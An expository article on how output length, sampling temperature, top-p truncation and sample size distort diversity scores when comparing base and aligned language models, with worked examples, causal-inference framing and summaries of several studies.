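# How output length, temperature and sample size distort diversity comparisons between base and aligned language models

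## What a diversity score measures when a base model is compared with an aligned one

Output diversity is how much the text produced by a language model varies. Researchers measure it by sampling outputs from the model, usually several for each of many prompts, and computing a score from them. They often use these scores to compare a base model with an aligned one. A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. An aligned model is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning), on pairs of answers ranked by preference (preference optimisation), or against a reward signal (reinforcement learning). For example, Meta's Llama-3-8B is a base model, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct is its aligned version.

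Several groups have reported that alignment narrows what a model writes. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found aligned versions of a model more predictable than their base model. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023, published 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lowers diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations. Both models in the second comparison count as aligned, so it measures the effect of one step within alignment and not the difference from the base model.

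### How a model produces an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output y of L tokens is therefore a product:

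Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L−1)

Two runs from the same prompt are identical until they first sample a different token, and after that each continues from its own text. Below, K is the number of outputs per prompt, P is the number of prompts, and L is the length of an output in tokens.

Temperature (T) divides every logit before the logits are converted to probabilities, so token i, with logit zᵢ, gets the probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 at T = 1, which leaves the model's own distribution unchanged. A lower temperature concentrates samples on the most likely token, so at T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. A higher temperature spreads samples more evenly, so at T = 2 they become 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12.

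Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, the first three tokens of the example remain because their probabilities add up to 0.95, and rescaling gives them 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The fourth can no longer occur. Holtzman et al. (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, justify this truncation on the grounds that the tail of a model's distribution is unreliable. Truncation is so common that a comparison "at T = 1" often includes it. For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, and Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, both sample at T = 1 with p = 0.9.

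### Variation between outputs and variation inside one

The word "diversity" covers two quantities that can move in opposite directions. Per-prompt diversity is how much several outputs for one prompt differ from each other. Within-text diversity is how varied the wording is inside a single output. Take a request for one sentence about nature, and three invented outputs:

1. A grey heron waits beside the quiet river.
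2. A grey heron waits beside the quiet river.
3. A grey heron waits beside the quiet lake.

Within-text diversity is as high as it can be because no sentence repeats a word, but per-prompt diversity is close to zero. The reverse case would be a broken model whose first output is the word "rain" eight times, its second "snow" eight times and its third "wind" eight times. Within-text diversity would be as low as it can be, but per-prompt diversity would be high because no two outputs share a word.

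The reported narrowing is mostly in per-prompt diversity. Kirk and colleagues measure this by computing a score D on the K outputs for each prompt and averaging over the P prompts. They also measure cross-prompt diversity by taking one output from each prompt and scoring the pooled set. This second score is low for a model that writes in the same manner whatever the request. Either score can be low without the other being low, and published papers do not always make clear which one a table shows.

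### The score families

Six families of scores recur in these comparisons. Two count words, three compare or group outputs by content, and one uses the model's probabilities directly.

Distinct-n is the simplest. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and the score pools the outputs and takes

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Repetition within a text lowers distinct-1 as much as repetition between texts. The heron sentences contain 9 different words among 24, so their distinct-1 is 0.375. The weather outputs contain 3 among 24, which gives 0.125. Distinct-1 therefore ranks the three heron sentences as the more diverse set, although they are near-copies of one another.

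Self-BLEU borrows BLEU, a measure from machine translation that gives the share of a text's n-grams (usually for n from 1 to 4, combined by a geometric mean) that also occur in reference texts, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Each output takes its turn as the text under test, with the others as references:

self-BLEU = (1/K) Σᵢ BLEU(yᵢ, all other outputs)

A high Self-BLEU score means that the outputs share many phrases and so have little diversity. The first two heron sentences score 1 and the third scores 0.84, for an average of 0.95. The weather outputs score 0. Self-BLEU therefore ranks the weather outputs as more diverse, while distinct-1 ranks them as less diverse. The Self-BLEU ranking is correct for per-prompt diversity.

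Neither score recognises a paraphrase. For that, researchers pass each output through an encoder, a second model that turns a text into a vector e (an embedding) so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The mean pairwise embedding distance is

D = 2/(K(K−1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Average pairwise embedding distance is higher when outputs differ more in content, as the encoder represents it. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 embedding-based measures and names this one as the most used.

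The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, starts from the K × K matrix of similarities between outputs. Dividing the matrix by K and taking its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_K gives

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of dissimilar outputs. It is 1 when all outputs are identical and K when no two are at all similar. It is higher when the outputs are spread evenly over many unlike kinds.

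A more direct way to count kinds is to sort the K outputs into groups that mean the same thing, or serve the user in the same way, and report the number of groups. This number of semantic clusters lies between 1 and K, and each new kind of answer adds one to it, however rare the answer is. Which outputs count as the same depends on the classifier used to sort them. Wang and colleagues sampled ten outputs per prompt and sorted them with a classifier trained on human judgements. They found an average of 8.13 clusters for Llama-3-8B and 2.58 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

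The three content scores can give conflicting results for the same outputs. The next table uses K = 16 and assumes that outputs are identical within a group and have zero similarity across groups.

| How the 16 outputs divide | Semantic clusters | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 1 | 2 | 1.26 | 0.13 |
| 8 and 8 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.53 |
| Four groups of 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
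| 16 different outputs | 16 | 16.00 | 1.00 |

The cluster count does not distinguish the first two rows. Mean pairwise distance clearly does, but it has little room to rise when diversity is already high. Between the last two rows, the number of groups quadruples while the distance rises by a quarter. Su and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity by separately varying the number of categories in a dataset, how evenly items are spread across them and how different the categories are. Several other measures did better than mean pairwise distance on all three. Each dataset had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for sets of 10 or 16 outputs.

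The last family needs no texts to be compared. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution, and the entropy rate is the average uncertainty per generated token:

entropy rate = (1/L) Σₜ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σ Pr(token) ln Pr(token) at step t

averaged over sampled outputs. Its exponential is the branching factor, which Yang and colleagues read as the effective number of plausible next tokens. In the four-token example above, that number is 2.8 at T = 1, 1.7 at T = 0.5 and 3.6 at T = 2. With top-p at 0.9 and T = 1 it is 2.4. The score rewards open choices at each step, whether or not they lead to outputs that a reader would call different: a model that hesitates between "big" and "large" gains as much as one that hesitates between two plots. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* accordingly treats the diversity of token predictions and the diversity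 of finished outputs as separate things, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

The choice of score family can reverse the finding with real models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family, using 16 outputs per prompt and the same sampling settings throughout. On a story-writing task, the mean pairwise distance fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 after all stages of reasoning-focused training, while a word-based score, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), rose from 0.23 to 0.80. EAD divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from uniform random draws of the same length. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models put the same content into varied words. Repetition within the base model's stories could also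 contribute to the rise in EAD, since EAD pools the outputs as distinct-n does and would penalise a looping text, as in the "rain" example.

None of the six scores measures whether an output is good. A string of random words gets an excellent distinct-n, although *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that people do not regard shuffled word order or nonsense words as diversity. This problem particularly affects base models because they fail to answer the prompt more often. In the Llama-3 comparison, a separate grading model gave the base model's outputs an average score of 1.28 and the aligned model's 7.62, so some of the base model's additional clusters may be different ways of failing to answer the question.

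### Which way the settings push each score

Even with one score and one pair of models, the result depends on output length, sampling settings and K. Longer texts reuse words, so distinct-n falls with length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that, in news summaries, length correlated highly with scores of the distinct-n type, moderately with scores based on pairwise similarity, and weakly with self-BLEU. There was one summary per article, so this is evidence about cross-prompt diversity. For the entropy rate, there is direct evidence from within outputs, where Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually declines as the text goes on.

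The effect of sampling settings is more uniform. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) held the number of outputs at 15, varied the temperature between 0.2 and 2.0 and found that diversity rose with temperature. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports a distinct-2 of 0.547 for the open model Pythia with nucleus sampling, which truncates the distribution, and 0.582 without it. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) tracks output length alongside temperature because a higher temperature may produce longer answers, which would also affect the score.

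Increasing K brings new clusters but also more repeated words, while an average over pairs has no built-in tendency to rise or fall. The table shows the direction each score usually moves when one setting increases and the others stay fixed. The length entries are least certain in the embedding-based rows, where much depends on the encoder. The entry for self-BLEU and K assumes that all other outputs serve together as references, as in the formula above.

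| Score | Longer outputs (L) | Higher temperature or higher top-p | More outputs per prompt (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Self-BLEU (higher means less diverse) | Moves little | Falls | Rises |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | Often falls | Rises | Unchanged on average |
| Vendi score | Often falls | Rises | Rises |
| Number of semantic clusters | No fixed direction | Rises | Rises |
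| Entropy rate and branching factor | Usually falls | Rises | Roughly unchanged on average |

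## Deciding what to hold fixed before measuring

Output length, sampling settings and sample size all affect diversity scores, so anyone comparing a base model with an aligned one has to decide which of them to hold fixed. The right choice depends on what the comparison is for.

A company choosing a model for a brainstorming tool wants to know how varied the answers will be in normal use. It should run each system at the settings the product would use and not control for length, because its users will read whatever length the model writes. A researcher studying what training does to a model may care more about the full distribution, meaning every output the model could produce and how probable each one is. That requires sampling at T = 1 without truncating the distribution and letting each output run to its natural end. Someone who suspects that a reported diversity gap only reflects longer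 or better answers would compare variety at equal length and quality.

These comparisons can give opposite answers for the same pair of models. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, drew 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task from the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. On story writing, the branching factor of Gemma-3-12B fell from 8.68 to 2.16 after tuning. Its total entropy, which adds up the uncertainty over a whole output, including the uncertainty about where to stop, rose from 692 to 892. The tuned model had fewer plausible options at each token but wrote for much longer: the published figures imply a mean length of about 330 tokens before tuning and 1,120 after. For Llama-3.1-8B the implied length fell from about 660 tokens to 440, and total entropy fell by 64%. (Sampling drew only from the 100 most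 likely tokens at each step, so these figures describe slightly truncated distributions.)

### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is a common cause of the thing under study and the outcome. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a router, a program that decides which model will answer each query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, the logs can make the larger model look worse than it is. As a diagram:

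choice of model ← difficulty of the prompt → score

The same thing would happen to a diversity comparison that took an aligned model's outputs from customer-service logs and a base model's from a story-writing project. Running both models on the same prompts removes this confounder.

A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome:

alignment → output length → diversity score

A second arrow runs directly from alignment to the score and represents everything else alignment changes, such as the range of ideas in the answers.

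Length belongs in the second diagram because training changes it. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a round of preference optimisation raised the mean response length on one benchmark from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The developers traced such growth to a reward model that scored verbose answers higher, and later added a length penalty to the reward.

Cheng and colleagues call length a "major confounder", but they also describe how fine-tuning changes it, which suggests that length is at least partly a mediator. Adjusting for it would then do more than remove a distortion. It would change the question from how fine-tuning affects diversity overall to how it affects diversity when length is held fixed.

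### Total and direct effects

The total effect of alignment is all the difference it makes to the score, including the part that comes through length. A direct effect is the difference that remains when length stays fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. A doctor needs the total effect to learn how much the drug helps patients who keep their present aspirin habits. The doctor needs the drug's direct effect, both with and without aspirin, to decide whether patients should take aspirin during treatment.

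For diversity, write S(model, L) for the average score of a model when its outputs have length L. Then:

total effect = S(aligned, its own length) − S(base, its own length)

controlled direct effect at L = S(aligned, L) − S(base, L)

Suppose that the base model normally writes 100 tokens and the aligned model 300, and that a score on which higher means more diverse takes these invented values:

| Model | Score at 100 tokens | Score at 300 tokens |
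|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Aligned | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The total effect is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. The direct effect is −0.10 at 100 tokens and −0.05 at 300. A paper could correctly report any of these three figures as "the diversity gap". The share of the total gap due to length is half if both models write 100 tokens and three quarters if both write 300. Pearl makes the general point that, outside linear systems, a direct effect depends on the level at which the mediator is held. Researchers who compare models "at equal length" should therefore state the length, and preferably test several.

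Pearl also defines a natural direct effect, which holds the mediator at the value it would have had without the treatment. Here that means holding the aligned model's output length at what the base model would have produced for each prompt. In the example, the natural direct effect equals the direct effect at 100 tokens, −0.10.

### Why realised length is a risky control

Researchers can generate outputs freely and then control for length, either by comparing only outputs of similar length or by including length in a regression. Both methods condition on realised length, the length that the outputs happened to have. Because alignment has already influenced that length, the outputs being compared may differ between the models in other ways.

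Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the problem with an imagined trial of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. An analyst compares only students with low political interest, measured after the class. If the class worked, the students who still have low interest after taking it are unusually hard to reach and disproportionately poor. The low-interest students who never took the class include many whose interest it would have raised. The comparison can therefore make a useful class appear to reduce turnout, even though the trial was randomised. This bias can be of any size and in either direction, and a larger sample does not remove it. Montgomery and colleagues found some form of this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014.

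A diversity comparison can go wrong in the same way. Suppose both models have a per-prompt diversity of 0.2 on 50 narrow prompts and 0.6 on 50 open prompts, and length has no effect on the score. The base model writes about 100 tokens for every prompt, while the aligned model writes 100 for narrow prompts and 300 for open ones. Over all prompts, each model averages 0.4. Controlling for length by keeping only outputs of about 100 tokens creates a gap of 0.2. The base model still averages 0.4, but the aligned model falls to 0.2 because all its remaining outputs come from narrow prompts.

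Matching outputs prompt by prompt would avoid this error only by dropping the open prompts. Selection can also happen within a prompt. If an aligned model's few short answers to a medical question all recommend seeing a doctor, they will be more alike than its answers to that question overall.

Results based on realised length therefore require caution. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used a judge model to compare unaligned with aligned responses and estimate how much safety alignment worsens responses in different languages. The disparity between languages shrank by roughly 30% when the analysis kept only length-matched pairs. Some of that reduction may come from length itself, and some from dropping the prompts and answers that didn't match.

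Regression can also give bad estimates when the data contain too little overlap in length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treat length as an unwanted mediator in a benchmark where a judge model compares answers. They predict the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length difference to zero. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out this weakness in their approach and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when there is too little overlap.

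### Assigning length: the Korean 27B study

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) reports a comparison of that kind. Its design carries over, but it measured disclosure rather than diversity, so its numbers don't indicate the size of any diversity gap.

Han fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 519 short Korean answers to change its response style. Han calls the starting model the base, but it already answered in bulleted lists under headings, so it was probably not a base model in the sense used here. Training cut the median response from at least 1,329 characters to 152. It also made the model less likely to include the warnings that Korean industry rules call for in answers about investments, such as that investors may lose their principal, although it had not targeted these warnings. The drop was about 22 percentage points with both a strict and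 a looser automatic detector.

Shorter answers leave less room for warnings, so length was an obvious possible explanation for the drop in disclosure. When Han first ran a regression with realised length as a covariate, the estimated effect of style training on disclosure changed from negative to positive. Han rejected this result because length is a post-treatment variable, meaning that the training can affect it, and the regression had over-adjusted for it.

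Han then put the same length target in the prompt for each model and repeated the test at four targets on an expanded set of 192 prompts. Han grouped responses by their assigned target, regardless of their actual length. This kept every prompt in the comparison for both models and avoided selecting responses by actual length.

| Length target in the prompt | Gap in points, looser detector | Gap in points, strict detector |
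|---|---|---|
| None | −22.3 | −21.8 |
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at the two longer targets and was indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter ones. Assigning length does not remove every effect. Another version of the model, which Han had trained to give the warnings, had a disclosure rate 60 to 82 points higher than the starting model's at every target, while writing shorter responses.

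Han concludes that length is enough to reproduce most of the original gap, which is a weaker claim than that style training reduced disclosure by shortening the answers. Han also could not confirm afterwards that each set of disclosure responses came from the intended model, because the test software had recorded the requested model name without checking which model was running.

Giving two models the same target length does not guarantee responses of equal length. With a target of 800 characters, the model trained to give warnings had a median response of 620 characters, against 1,062 for the starting model. Asking for brevity may also change what a model includes. Strictly, the design measures how two models differ when given the same length instruction.

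To apply the method to diversity, an experimenter would draw K outputs per prompt from each model at several target lengths and score each target separately. However, the base model may ignore the target. Cheng and colleagues found that base models often treated a story prompt as a short text to continue. Including examples of the desired length in the prompt may help, but the experimenter should check the actual lengths either way. Truncation, matching and regression, which are applied to finished outputs instead, also have drawbacks.

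### Quality is also a result of training

Alignment makes more outputs acceptable, so a quality filter also conditions on something that training has changed. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, show how much the measured diversity depends on the way the filter enters the score. For programming tasks, they counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned an output on every test, and they treated two programs as the same if their outputs matched on all tests. One of their scores divides the number of different valid programs by K.

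Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model and an aligned model make 10 attempts each. The base model gives 2 valid programs, both different, and the aligned model gives 9 valid programs of 5 different kinds. On the score just described, the aligned model gets 0.5 and the base model 0.2. Among valid programs alone, the base model is more varied, with 2 kinds in 2 programs compared with 5 in 9. In the real results, preference-tuned models also produced more kinds of valid program in total, but their valid programs were more alike.

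Dividing by all K outputs keeps failures in the calculation and estimates the total effect on usable variety. If only valid outputs are scored, each model's behavior determines which of its outputs are compared. Han gives an example from a test of social bias in which the correct response to an ambiguous question is that the answer is unknown. After safety training, the number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, but their share of the model's substantive answers rose from 86% to 93%, which makes the model look more biased. Of those 535 answers, 517 were on questions that had already received a stereotyped answer before the training. The share rose because the model had stopped giving substantive answers to most of the other questions.

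The same caution applies to estimates of how much of a diversity gap comes from the aligned model making fewer errors and how much from real narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues compared the drop in embedding distance over all outputs with the drop over correct outputs only. The drop among correct outputs was 83% as large as the full drop on a test of following format instructions, and 38% as large on a set of short Python problems. This is good evidence that the balance differs between tasks. The percentages are less reliable as measures of how much each cause contributes, since a base model's correct outputs may come mostly from easier prompts.

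### Settings that the experimenter chooses

The experimenter chooses temperature, top-p and K, so differences in these settings are not effects of alignment. If a study samples the base model at T = 1 and the aligned model at T = 0.6, part of the measured diversity gap comes from the protocol.

Karouzos and colleagues used T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95 for all 13 of their checkpoints, although the recommended temperature for the base model was 1.0. Shared settings suit a controlled comparison of checkpoints, but the same temperature can affect two distributions differently. A comparison of systems as used could reasonably give each model its own settings, but the result would then describe the model and its settings together. The sample size, K, should be equal in both kinds of comparison.

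The experimenter also chooses the cap on output length, but the cap affects how long outputs actually are and can cut off one model's more often than the other's. In Han's measurements of response style, 75% of the starting model's responses reached a cap of 700 tokens, so the true difference in length was larger than recorded. An experimenter who wants to let length vary freely needs a cap that almost no output reaches.

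The table matches each question to the controls it needs.

| Question | What the comparison estimates | Length | Quality | Sampling settings and K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How varied are the answers people get from each system? | Total effect of switching systems | Leave free | Leave free and report it | Each system's usual settings; same K |
| How does alignment change the full distribution? | Total effect of training | Leave free, with a cap that almost no output reaches | Leave free | T = 1 without truncation; same K |
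| Is the aligned model less varied at the same length? | Controlled direct effect at each length tested | Assign the same targets to both models; report each target | Leave free and report it | Same settings; same K |
| How many different acceptable answers do K draws give? | Total effect on usable variety | Leave free | Count only acceptable outputs, but divide by all K | Same settings; same K |
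| Are acceptable answers of the same length more alike? | Difference between selected outputs, which may include selection bias | Assign the same targets to both models | Apply one threshold to both; report how many outputs pass for each prompt | Same settings; same K before filtering |

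## How longer outputs lower word-based diversity scores

Distinct-1 divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Every extra word raises the total, but it raises the number of different words only if it has not appeared before. This becomes less likely as the text grows, so the score falls with length even when the writer is the same. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) points out that psychologists had already noticed this in samples of children's speech in the 1940s.

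### The expected number of different words

A random source shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a program writes a text of L words by drawing each one independently from a vocabulary of V equally likely words. One draw misses a given word, such as "river", with probability 1 − 1/V. All L draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/V)^L, so "river" appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/V)^L. Adding this up over all V words gives

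expected different words = V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^L)

Dividing by L gives the expected distinct-1. For a vocabulary of 1,000 words:

| Length of the text | Expected different words | Expected distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 394 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 865 | 0.43 |

The same program generated all four texts. Liu and colleagues, who use this formula as the denominator of EAD, also tested the effect on samples. For each of several sentence lengths, they drew 2,000 sentences from an artificial word distribution and 2,000 from a collection of film subtitles. Distinct-1 fell sharply in both sets as the sentences got longer.

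Distinct-2 falls more slowly with length than distinct-1. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million ordered pairs, so a random text of 500 words would rarely repeat one. Real texts repeat pairs such as "of the", so their distinct-2 also falls as they get longer.

### Skewed frequencies and Heaps' law

Writers use a few words very often and most words rarely. According to Zipf's law, the second most common word is about half as frequent as the first, the third about a third as frequent, and so on. If word i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of different words in a text of L words becomes Σᵢ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^L). If the same 1,000 words follow Zipf's law, distinct-1 falls by a third, from about 0.63 at 100 words to 0.42 at 500, compared with 17% when all words are equally likely.

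Real vocabularies also have no fixed limit of 1,000 words. Heaps' law describes how the number of different words grows with the total number of words N:

different words = k × N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Under Heaps' law, a text of N words contains about k × N^β distinct words. The review *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) reports that this law follows from Zipf's law under mild assumptions and usually holds over a few orders of magnitude, with vocabulary growth slowing further in very long texts. Dividing by N gives distinct-1 = k × N^(β−1), so doubling the amount of text multiplies the score by 2^(β−1). With β = 0.6, each doubling lowers the score by about 24%.

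Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fitted Heaps' law to the answers that people and 12 language models gave to the same large set of requests. The exponent β was 0.62 for the people and between 0.53 and 0.58 for the models. The models also wrote far more: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 248 tokens per answer and the people 79. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference in distinct-1 comes from length:

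| Text | Total tokens | Distinct-1 from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 1.0 million | 0.064 |
| Llama's answers to the same number of requests | 3.2 million | 0.026 |
| Llama's answers, reduced to the human total | 1.0 million | 0.043 |

Length accounts for a little under half of the gap between the first two rows. The rest remains when the sizes are equal, because Llama's vocabulary grows more slowly.

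Such curves describe large pools of text and give impossible results for single outputs. For any text shorter than about 900 tokens, the curve fitted to Llama predicts more distinct words than the text contains in total.

The exponent also differs between models, so the same increase in length lowers distinct-1 more for some models than for others. In *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora*, Lai, Randhawa and Sheridan (2023) gave three small base models from the GPT-Neo family the first five words of each of 500,000 medical abstracts and had them write the rest. The exponents for the generated text were between 0.72 and 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the original abstracts. Doubling the text lowers distinct-1 by about 17% at an exponent of 0.72 and by 27% at Llama's 0.55. The two studies used different kinds of text, so this difference can't be used to estimate the effect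 of alignment. A high exponent is also not always a good sign. Lai and colleagues traced the fast vocabulary growth to words that appeared only once, and in the smallest model's output many of these were not real words.

### Which outputs go into one calculation

An experimenter can calculate distinct-n for each output and average the results, pool the K outputs for each prompt and average over prompts, or pool the whole test set. The first method measures within-text diversity. The second also counts repetition between outputs for the same prompt, and the third adds repetition between prompts. The effect of length depends on the number of words in each calculation, which is L, K × L or P × K × L respectively, for P prompts and outputs of L words.

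Suppose that a base model and an aligned model both draw words at random from the same 1,000 equally likely words. They are equally varied by construction, but the base model writes 100 words per output and the aligned model 300. With ten outputs for each of 100 prompts, the expected scores are:

| Outputs in one calculation | Distinct-1, base | Distinct-1, aligned | Aligned as a share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
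| One output | 0.95 | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ten outputs for one prompt | 0.63 | 0.32 | 50% |
| All 1,000 outputs | 0.010 | 0.003 | 33% |

A paper that used the second row would report that alignment halved diversity. The third row is an extreme case because both models have used every word in the vocabulary, so the score depends only on the amount of text. Real vocabularies keep growing as the text gets longer, so with β = 0.55, tripling the text would leave 61% of the score instead of 33%.

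Length can also reverse a real difference. If the aligned model drew from 2,000 words instead of 1,000, it would have twice the base model's vocabulary, but its distinct-1 over ten outputs would be 0.52, still below the base model's 0.63.

Published studies measure diversity over different sets of text. Wang and colleagues pool the ten outputs for one prompt, while *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* joins a model's outputs for different inputs into a single text. Schaffelder and Gatt report a lexical diversity of 89.15 for human answers, based on self-BLEU, but it is unclear which text the score covers. Their main text describes comparing each response with all the others, but the caption of the table that reports the score describes diversity within individual responses.

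### Compression ratio

The compression ratio measures repetition by how much a compression program shrinks a text. The usual program, gzip, replaces a string of characters that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence, so repetitive texts shrink more. As with distinct-n, a longer text looks less diverse because the more text gzip has already processed, the more likely the next phrase is to have an earlier match. Very short texts also compress poorly because the file format has a fixed overhead.

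Whether a higher compression ratio means more or less diversity depends on how the ratio is defined. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* divides the original size by the compressed size, so a higher ratio means less diversity, and longer outputs raise it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) joins the responses for one prompt and divides their compressed size by their original size, so a higher ratio means more diversity, and longer outputs lower it.

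Gzip can only match text against the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words. *Less is More* (2022) identifies this limited range as a weakness for large collections of text. If a model writes ten outputs of 100 words, gzip can match the last with the first. If the outputs are 1,000 words each, the first and last are too far apart, and gzip would miss the repetition even if they were identical. Longer outputs can therefore hide repetition between texts while adding repetition inside them. Joining the same outputs in a different order may also change the score.

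*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) measured how the compressibility of single documents changes as sentences are added one at a time. After about 20 sentences, human text stopped becoming more compressible, but text from language models continued to do so. The gap between them therefore depends on how many sentences are measured. The published curve does not separate the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, so repetitive loops in the base models' text could explain part of the continued rise in compressibility.

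### Self-BLEU

Length affects self-BLEU less because the score counts matching phrases of up to four words and divides the matches by the length of the output under test. In the random example with 1,000 words, about 9% of the single words in a 100-word output would match a second output of the same length, and about 23% would if both outputs had 300 words. But there are a trillion possible four-word sequences, so chance matches of that length are extremely rare in either case. Self-BLEU usually takes the geometric mean of the match rates for the four phrase lengths, so the rarity of four-word matches keeps the whole score low.

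Real outputs also share phrases for other reasons, and greater length can then raise diversity scores instead. Suppose every answer opens with the same 20-word introduction and then differs from the others. The introduction makes up 20% of a 100-word answer but only 7% of a 300-word answer. Self-BLEU therefore falls as the answers get longer, and they look more diverse even though the model still repeats the whole introduction every time.

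Even when two samples contain the same amount of text, the way an experimenter divides it into segments can change a self-BLEU comparison. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compared equal amounts of text from a model before and after nine rounds of training on its own output. When the segments ended at line breaks, the change in self-BLEU was close to zero and its direction varied across five runs with different random seeds. With segments of exactly 50 tokens, self-BLEU fell in all five runs.

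### Measurements on language-model output

The main systematic evidence comes from *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*. Six instruction-tuned models (Llama-2, GPT-4, FlanT5-XXL, StableLM, Mistral and StableBeluga) summarised 500 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. On CNN/DailyMail the average summary ranged from 55 words for GPT-4 to 133 for StableLM. The study then correlated each score on that dataset with the number of words that each model had written. It gives the size of each correlation without its sign:

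| Score | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Self-repetition (four-word sequences that recur in other summaries) | 0.904 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence, averaged over pairs) | 0.875 |
| Compression ratio | 0.867 |
| N-gram diversity (distinct-1 to distinct-4, added together) | 0.810 |
| BERTScore (embedding-based similarity, averaged over pairs) | 0.579 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.235 |

The study describes pairwise similarity as only moderately correlated with length. This is true of BERTScore but not of ROUGE-L, another pairwise score, which has one of the highest correlations in the table.

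The low correlation for self-BLEU, 0.235, is weak evidence because with only six models it is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Self-BLEU was also close to zero for every model, between 0 and 0.047, because summaries of different articles share few phrases. Outputs for the same prompt share many more, so the result may not apply to per-prompt diversity.

A second test in the same study gives more direct evidence. All the texts for each article were cut to the length of the shortest. On CNN/DailyMail, StableLM's compression ratio fell from 2.72 to 2.39 and GPT-4's from 2.36 to 2.29, which reduced the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.11. The ratio for the human-written news articles also fell, from 2.62 to 2.27, because there was less text to compress.

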